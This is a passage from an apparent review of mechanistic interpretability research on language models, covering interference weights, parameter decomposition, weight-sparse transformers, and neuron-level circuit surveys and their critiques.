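[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Suppose a feature should detect a sum of 5 by adding one weight for each of the two numbers and activating when the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must both exceed the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four weights, so at least one of them must exceed it too, and the feature wrongly activates for that pair. No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step from separate features for the two numbers, so the network needs an intermediate layer of combinations.

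Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers. The model seems to combine many partial rules, some about size and some about digits, instead of adding columns and carrying as children learn to do at school.

This account is general in that one set of connections covers all 10,000 inputs. It succeeded because, for addition of small numbers, researchers could list every input, exclude nearly all the features that cause interference, and see exactly what each remaining feature responds to. They can't do this for a topic such as harmful requests. The account also describes the transcoder's connections, and the model itself might work somewhat differently. The reported interventions test the paths for 36 + 59, so the evidence for the wider diagram is less direct. The weights also leave out attention, so they don't show how the two numbers reach the equals sign, where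 the model computes the answer.

Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone. They mistook a lookup feature for 6 + 9 for a sum feature for totals ending in 5, because of what followed it in the examples. They also had trouble telling apart features that measured size at different precisions. Some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers just because those numbers were common in the text, and these were hard to distinguish from features that really were that selective. They found the errors by using the complete grids. No such grid exists for dozens of slightly different features about refusing a request, so similar errors in labelling them could easily go unnoticed.

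The researchers had some success interpreting the weights outside arithmetic. For example, the features with large weights to a general "harmful request" feature represented specific kinds of harm. But they found most general connections between features difficult to understand.

### Interference in toy models

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies interference where the right answer is known, using small networks trained to imitate a larger set of connections through a narrow layer. The simplest network copies 100 inputs to 100 outputs through 20 dimensions. Each output should depend only on its own input, so the ideal weights are 1 from each input to its own output and 0 everywhere else, but a layer with 20 dimensions cannot achieve this.

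An even smaller case has five features in two dimensions. Training can arrange them like the corners of a regular pentagon, and the inner products then give each feature a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. The task is only to copy the features, and the −0.81 arises because five directions don't fit into a plane without overlapping. Someone reading the weights might instead conclude that the features inhibit one another for a reason.

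One way to define interference is to compare each weight with the value it would have if the network had enough room. Another is to remove the weight and see whether the network's errors increase. Olah and colleagues mostly used the second test. They also trained the same network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were large and positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

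In this first network, most interference weights were small, and a cut-off would have removed them. A harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of connections, was closer to what researchers see in language models. In it, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. In another experiment, the network had two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups were never active together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative.

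Testing every weight by removing it is infeasible in a real model, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues used the toy networks to measure how much of the total benefit was preserved by scores that need less computation, including TWERA, and the results looked promising. They present all of this as preliminary, but suspect that interference weights are "the fundamental bottleneck preventing us from global circuit analysis". They also say that Anthropic designed attribution graphs largely to avoid the problem.

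Olah and colleagues would like to separate the two kinds of weight and then mostly ignore interference weights when studying whether a model is aligned, since the model gains nothing from them. But they are not fully convinced that this is safe. Interference weights still affect what the model computes, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

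### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson identified individual interference weights in a language model trained on real text. The model has one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those through attention. This expanded the model to 331 million weights.

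They scored weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output, whether good or bad. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when they remove it, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, the effectiveness is approximately:

½ w² × E[s² p(1 − p)]

Here s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.000008, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. The smaller weight is 10,000 times as effective because the larger one supports a token to which the model gives almost no probability.

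The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions" rather than "E", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible endings in capital letters.

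This is strong evidence that interference exists in trained models. Both ends of the connection are tokens rather than features from a dictionary, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the strange weight.

Some large weights were helpful and others were misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, which were helpful. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those down the list, though some harmful weights remained among the top ones. Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and the most effective helpful weight of each type was at least 10 times as effective as any harmful one.

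Even a correct weight can mislead if someone reads it in isolation. One feature activates at line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions, which misleadingly suggests that the line break's place in the text matters. Turner and colleagues found that attention supplies a nearly opposite input from positions, so the two roughly cancel. The weights with the most effect were negative ones from other kinds of blank space. Attention detects the surrounding code at both line breaks and other blank spaces, and the negative weights keep the feature off at the other blank spaces.

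Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a small set of readable connections. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the model's loss (its average prediction error), which was 3.38 on test text, by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But performance suffered badly when they kept only 1% of the weights, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

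A better score would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly helpful weights would still number in the tens of millions across the model. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would require only 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, but that is still nearly three times the number of parameters in the original one-layer language model.

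Turner and colleagues conclude that finding interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading general circuits. They think the main problem is the choice of units. For example, the model may have a rule that any token ending a word makes any token starting a new word more likely. This one rule becomes millions of separate weights, all of them helpful, when it is written in terms of individual tokens.

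Another approach is to discourage unnecessary connections during training instead of removing them afterwards. The blog post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes dictionaries trained together with a mask that deletes most of the virtual weights between features. Two features are then connected either on every input or on none, and the remaining connections can be inhibitory. In an early test on Pythia-70M, with about 100 connections per feature, many of the features and connections were readable. But the dictionaries reproduced the model's activations poorly, many features stopped activating, and the attention patterns still came from the original model. The post reaches no firm conclusion about whether the approach works. Feature splitting was another problem, because if the dictionary has no feature for animals in general, a later feature that responds to animals needs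 separate connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and perhaps hundreds of others.

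## Controlled experiments: parts trained to hold across inputs

Transcoder training rewards sparse features that reproduce activations, but not connections that hold on every input. Two other lines of research train for that generality. In one, researchers split an ordinary model's weights into parts and check throughout training that the parts an input doesn't need can be kept or removed without changing the output. In the other, they train a new model with so few connections that people can follow them directly.

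### Splitting weight matrices into pieces

The first approach is parameter decomposition. Its latest version, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, who designed it to approach their condition for joining explanations. VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and a leftover:

W = u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + u<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + … + Δ

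Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it computes a single number, v · x, from the incoming vector x and outputs u multiplied by that number. If v is (1, −1), u is (0, 2) and x is (5, 2), the piece computes 3 and outputs (0, 6). A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The leftover Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

A second network uses the model's activations to predict how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. If the prediction is g, multiplying the piece by any number between g and 1 should leave the model's output unchanged. A piece with g = 1 must therefore stay as it is, while one with g = 0 can be scaled down or removed. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions together to make the importances as low as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

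There are too many combinations of multipliers to test them all, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD, 2025) draws them at random. VPD also uses gradients to search for the combination that changes the output most. SPD succeeded attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first method of this kind, and needs less compute. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then adapted SPD to text. If a separate small network scores each piece from the activation at one position, it may have to give both occurrences of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for the output. The adapted method therefore scores pieces and positions together.

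VPD also discourages pieces that combine two mechanisms. Suppose two mechanisms write in the same direction u but read different directions, v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub>. Their sum, u(v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>)<sup>T</sup>, is also a rank-one matrix, so training could merge them. If the model needs each mechanism on 100 tokens, and never both at once, it needs the merged piece on 200, so the total importance is 200 either way. VPD adds a penalty of roughly n × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + n) for a piece that the model needs on n tokens. This penalty totals about 1,332 for two separate pieces and 1,530 for the merged piece, which favours keeping them separate.

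### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all the attention and MLP matrices of their 67-million-parameter, four-layer model. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, and an average token needed 205 of them.

The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.72 with all the pieces but no leftover, 2.84 with random multipliers, and 2.95 with only the pieces whose importance was above 0.1. The original model had reached a loss of 2.95 after about 11% of its training, so the pieces the method selects for each token leave out much of what the model learned later.

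The results on feature splitting were better. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available pieces. Each time, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, with about the same accuracy and sparsity. Transcoders used nearly all their features, whether the dictionary held 4,000 or 32,000.

The "during" example shows why VPD tends not to split one piece into several. If VPD used separate pieces for wars and holidays, each carrying the general signal, the search could switch the holiday piece back on in a text about a war. The general signal would then be too strong, and the output would change. A stable number of pieces removes one of the main obstacles to combining explanations of different prompts, though it doesn't prove that separate runs find the same pieces.

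VPD was less clearly ahead on other measures. It needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss when each method had its usual training objective, but not when Bushnaq and colleagues matched the objectives. A language model rated VPD's parts about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features.

The method also provides a unit for attention, which Luger and colleagues had lacked. For a token x and an earlier token y, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of query pieces and key pieces:

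score = Σ (v<sub>q</sub> · x)(u<sub>q</sub> · R u<sub>k</sub>)(v<sub>k</sub> · y)

R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, so the middle factor depends only on the weights and that distance, not on the text. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which form 720 pairs, few enough to inspect. In one pair, both pieces are active on nearly every token, and together they direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect. Another pair connects verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it".

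These are general connections for a mechanism that attribution graphs usually freeze. But according to the discussion below Bushnaq and colleagues' online announcement, the method would have difficulty separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

### Tracing pronouns and brackets

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces that matter for this one prediction, again testing against damaging combinations. They were left with 150 and traced the two strongest paths by hand. One uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female to the next token. The other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns.

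A simpler search, which removes everything else at once, found six pieces. They lie on the same two paths and give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the whole model. They also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But when the researchers put other pieces back in a damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150 pieces in the same test. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they omit whatever holds back competing answers in the full model.

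The bracket example shows the difference more directly. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Attention in the second layer brings information about the opening bracket to "v", which helps the third layer look for an opening bracket. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention output pieces at "v" from the original model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. When they removed the same pieces from a circuit of 158 pieces with everything else switched off, the probability stayed near 1. When they removed them from that circuit with a damaging combination of other pieces present, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

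Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this problem affects much of the published work on circuits, because researchers usually test a circuit with only one way of removing the rest of the model. Their examples make this plausible, but the examples concern two behaviours of one small model and parts much smaller than attention heads.

The case studies still explain only chosen prompts. The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same position in the graph for the princess, but nobody has worked out what all of them do together. The connections are also less general than the pieces, because Bushnaq and colleagues measured them with gradients on one prompt at a time. They acknowledge that nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone.

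Editing a piece is a broader test, because the change applies to every text. One piece in the third layer is active almost only on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues changed its output to promote "o", which turns emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. They compared it with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable change to the weights. LoRA trained on ten examples had smaller side effects on nearby text but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller in both places. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, but the result shows that understanding a piece can be enough to change a behaviour across many inputs, at least when the pieces involved are used for little else.

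### How much damage unimportant pieces can do

The main weakness of the decomposition is that a longer search finds far more damaging combinations. The table shows how far the output moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, when the search could change only pieces that VPD considered unimportant:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
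| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means the probability of the tokens the original model would produce falls by a geometric average factor of about 2.3. At 40.2, almost nothing remains of the original predictions. The guarantee that explanations of single inputs can be joined therefore doesn't hold for this decomposition.

Joining explanations might still work in practice. It adds the pieces that other inputs need, and that combination is unlikely to be the worst one possible. The modest loss under random multipliers is encouraging, but joining doesn't add pieces at random either. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future searches focus on sums of pieces that other inputs in the same batch need, which would test joining more directly.

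### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took the second approach. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

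To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) when all other nodes were replaced with their average values on the training text. A node is a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream. At the same loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a comparable model with ordinary, dense weights. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

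The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
3. A positive signal makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative one with a single mark.

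Leo Gao (2025), in a summary post with the same title, describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". This is true of the connections, which are entries in the model's weight matrices. But the search that picks them out uses one task, and the parts may do other things on other tasks. The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four central parts and the rest of the model. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't.

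The best evidence that a circuit captured something general comes from another task, in which the model must close a flat list with "]" or a nested list with "]]". The circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and outputs "]]" if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with "]".

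Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists. It also wrongly outputs "]]" for a flat list if an earlier comment contains unmatched opening brackets. The circuit therefore predicted errors on inputs outside the task. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they use a similar average, although the error could have another cause.

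The readable circuits came from three tasks that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even the bracket circuit would probably be hard to find without examples of the task, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model.

### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked readable. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour that the model didn't have. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or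 "she".

Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In the prompts Drori used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 89% of such prompts and on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it can't simply have been choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders were the same.

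Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori's choice to replace removed nodes with zeros may also be part of the problem, since it gave smaller circuits than the averages that Gao and colleagues used. A developer of parameter decomposition suggested in a comment that researchers remove random or deliberately damaging subsets of nodes instead of all of them at once. VPD uses this remedy, which would address the same failure as in the princess example. But nobody knows yet whether sparse models would keep their advantage in circuit size under such a test.

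Making weights sparse also doesn't determine which circuit to report. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in short logical proofs. A dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to share many attention heads when Sheng and Fu used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores, but far fewer when they broke ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was low, sometimes close to chance.

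### Explaining one weight on all text

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights from MLP blocks across text like the model's training data, without choosing a task. To find the inputs on which each weight matters, they removed it and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules to describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

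They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't:

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the damage repaired by restoring the weight where the rule applies, and inverse is the share repaired by restoring it everywhere else. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. To pass, a rule needed a score of at least 0.75 and could apply to at most half of all tokens. For the strictest result, it also had to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

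In the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights had such a rule, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse story model, 1.5% in its dense counterpart, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects had one. The ranking was the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules.

This is direct evidence that sparse training makes some parts easier to explain on all text, but most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained. Some of the failures may have occurred because the rules could describe only nearby tokens. More importantly, a successful rule shows when a weight matters, but not what the model uses it for.

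### Extending the methods to large models

Sparse models need too much computation to replace ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As of November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

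Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP block. They also trained the pair to reproduce the dense model's output when a computation began in one model and finished in the other. They could then change a readable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model.

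In one test, changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. In another, making "return True" look like "while True" raised the probability of a colon, though less steeply. The translated directions therefore affect the dense model as expected, but the tests don't show that it uses the same circuit. The dense model also had only four layers.

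Parameter decomposition doesn't need a bridge, because it starts from an ordinary model. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". This seems optimistic given how far the output moved under longer searches. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that when they used VPD with its original objective to replace a single matrix in larger models, it didn't reproduce the original accurately enough for their comparison of circuits, so they had to use a variant trained to match the matrix's output.

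Their own method, sparse weight decomposition (SWD), combines ideas from both lines of work. It approximates an existing weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one piece, like those in VPD, but each piece has few connections, as in a sparse model. SWD doesn't need a second network to predict importance, and it matched the accuracy of transcoders using less than 1% as much training data. Its circuits also needed fewer connections to reach the same performance.

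Yan and colleagues applied SWD to one MLP matrix in each of several models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, after training the nonzero values some more. They fitted the pieces only to reproduce the original matrices or their outputs and, in the full replacement, to predict the next token, without requiring that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. They then selected circuits by average performance on familiar tasks, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and replaced everything else with its average. The experiments show that researchers can obtain sparse pieces from a large model with little compute, but they don't test whether explanations built from those pieces hold for other inputs or can be combined.

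## Large surveys: neurons and graphs compared over many inputs

Researchers can also look for general findings by examining thousands of a model's parts, or hundreds of prompts, without changing the model. Language models then do much of the reading that people did in the first case studies. In 2026 several groups applied this approach to neurons, which most of the field had abandoned in favour of learned features.

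### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons have an advantage over dictionary features because they are part of the model. They leave no error term, and the set of neurons is fixed, whereas retraining a dictionary can produce different features. The main objection to using neurons was that their circuits were much larger than feature circuits, as Marks and colleagues had found on subject-verb agreement.

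In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this gap to how earlier studies measured neurons. An MLP block computes each neuron's activation, then multiplies the activations by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons counted the coordinates of that vector, each of which mixes all the block's neurons. When Arora and colleagues counted the activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the architecture encourages concepts to line up with individual neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, whereas nothing singles out the coordinates of the output vector.

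They closed the rest of the gap by changing the attribution method. Integrated gradients needs several backward passes and can be noisy in deep models. Their alternative, RelP, holds the attention patterns, the normalisation and the nonlinear part of each neuron fixed at their values on the prompt, much as an attribution graph does. One backward pass through this simplified model then gives a score for every neuron:

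score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × (slope of the output with respect to v in the simplified model)

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on a sentence, and v(x′) is its activation on a version with the opposite grammatical number. The researchers averaged the scores over 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates, selected the highest-scoring neurons, and tested them in the original Llama 3.1 8B on 40 other pairs. A circuit of about 200 neurons kept nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were about the same size.

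This removes a common argument against neurons, but the result is still a task-level circuit. It comes from averages over a few templates, and the test replaces everything outside the circuit with average values. Arora and colleagues note that both the neurons in a circuit and their connections may depend on the input.

### Sorting a neuron's uses into modes

In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the two signs push the output in opposite directions. Researchers therefore often describe each sign, or "pole", separately.

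Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, surveyed the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for the interpretability company Goodfire. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. To test how many activations matter, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

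For each neuron's strong activations, they then traced which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used the output, and clustered these small circuits into modes. Two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. This partly addresses the criticism in *NeuronScope* (2026) that researchers usually give each neuron a single description, which becomes vague when the neuron responds to several unrelated patterns.

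AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A language model that had read the description judged whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, these predictions recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
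- A language model used the description to write new text. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so a description as loose as "American geography" would do almost as well as the right one. Writing new text is a harder test because the description has to work outside the sample it came from. These results apply mainly to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

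### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have only one effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a layer 28 neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A description of its inputs would have to cover both hacking and the Bible, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". Much of the earlier work relied on automatic descriptions of when a neuron fires, and the one for this neuron doesn't mention John.

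Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme sampled many cases and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of them. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

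The 1% figure describes only what a neuron writes, so it doesn't show whether each neuron has one meaning. It also doesn't explain why the neuron fires on both the password cracker and the Gospel, which someone would also need to know to predict when the model will say "John" on new text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* by Shone and Dunlap (2026), neurons chosen using their descriptions and outputs, with no further training, detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

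### Are networks already legible?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay that Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, makes the strongest claim for neurons. Cammarata, also at Goodfire, co-authored *Zoom In* and now thinks that its main example of superposition, the car signal spread over dog neurons, was a misreading. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

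InceptionV1's deepest layers were still a problem for this view, because hardly any neurons in the last layer were interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. In a version with the same size and training data, but with changes that help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to arbitrary mixtures.

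Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures come from what the essay calls recursive generalisation, where a neuron gradually extends its original job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they had nothing in common.

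The percentages are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one calls a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and the tools have changed since then, so the rise to 90% doesn't measure how much clearer the neurons have become.

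The critics' most detailed reply concerns sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Goodfire's figure of 92.2% came from one model, and measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, they found how many neurons they had to keep on every token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss:

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
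|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These four families are dense models, without experts. The share of neurons needed falls as models get larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the total number of neurons grows much faster, so the number at work on one token still rises.

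They also suspect that the router makes expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly code to one expert, a neuron there will seem to specialise in code because it receives little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. They had not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token, or run their planned test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

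The 286,000 neurons are consistent with the 200 that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement, because the smaller set accounts for one contrast and the larger set for the whole prediction. The 200 carry the difference between singular and plural while every other neuron is set to its average for that kind of sentence. The 286,000 have to preserve everything that affects the next token, with the remaining neurons set to zero.

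testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different objection. Interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate new and harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, so it matters which texts the researchers study. This applies directly to modes, since a mode that never occurs in the sample won't appear in the catalogue. The Colorado neuron's rare tornado mode is an example of something a smaller sample might have missed.

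### A catalogue of neurons as a global account

A correct description of every neuron in a large model would hold for all text, unlike an attribution graph. But a global account also needs the connections, which may be hard to interpret even when the units they connect are easy to understand. In Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, even the weights between plain tokens could be misleading.

Neurons would probably have the same trouble, because they communicate through the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata about the neurons, arguing that superposition there would create too much noise. Linsefors also notes that VPD found fewer MLP pieces than there are neurons, but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where much more compression is needed. If this is right, a neuron can have one clear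 function and still have misleading weights to many other neurons.

The catalogue would also leave out attention, which has no neurons, and explain little about how thousands of weak contributions combine. Goodfire's modes also record which neurons activate a given neuron and which use its output, but those links come from strong activations in a sample of text. A catalogue could serve as a dictionary for reading circuits, making every later explanation quicker to write and easier to check, but researchers would still have to find out what the neurons do together.

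### Grouping neurons across many graphs

To make attribution graphs readable, people have grouped related features by hand, one prompt at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this for whole sets of prompts. Their system can work with any kind of feature, but they used neurons and the same RelP scores as in their earlier study. It has four steps:

1. Trace a circuit on each prompt, back from the five most likely next tokens.
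2. Describe each neuron on each prompt by two lists of numbers: how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the five candidates.
3. Measure how similar these profiles are for every pair of neurons, average over prompts, and cluster the neurons into a number of groups that the researcher chooses.
4. Have a language model describe each group, and score the description by how well another model can predict the group's profile from it.

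The third step decides what counts as the same role. On a single prompt, let a be the similarity of two neurons' input lists and b the similarity of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Then:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so a = 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Their output similarity is negative, so b is set to 0 and the result is also 0. An ordinary average could still have put the two neurons in one group, where their effects would partly cancel. On a set of questions about state capitals, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output with this method, compared with 10–14% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

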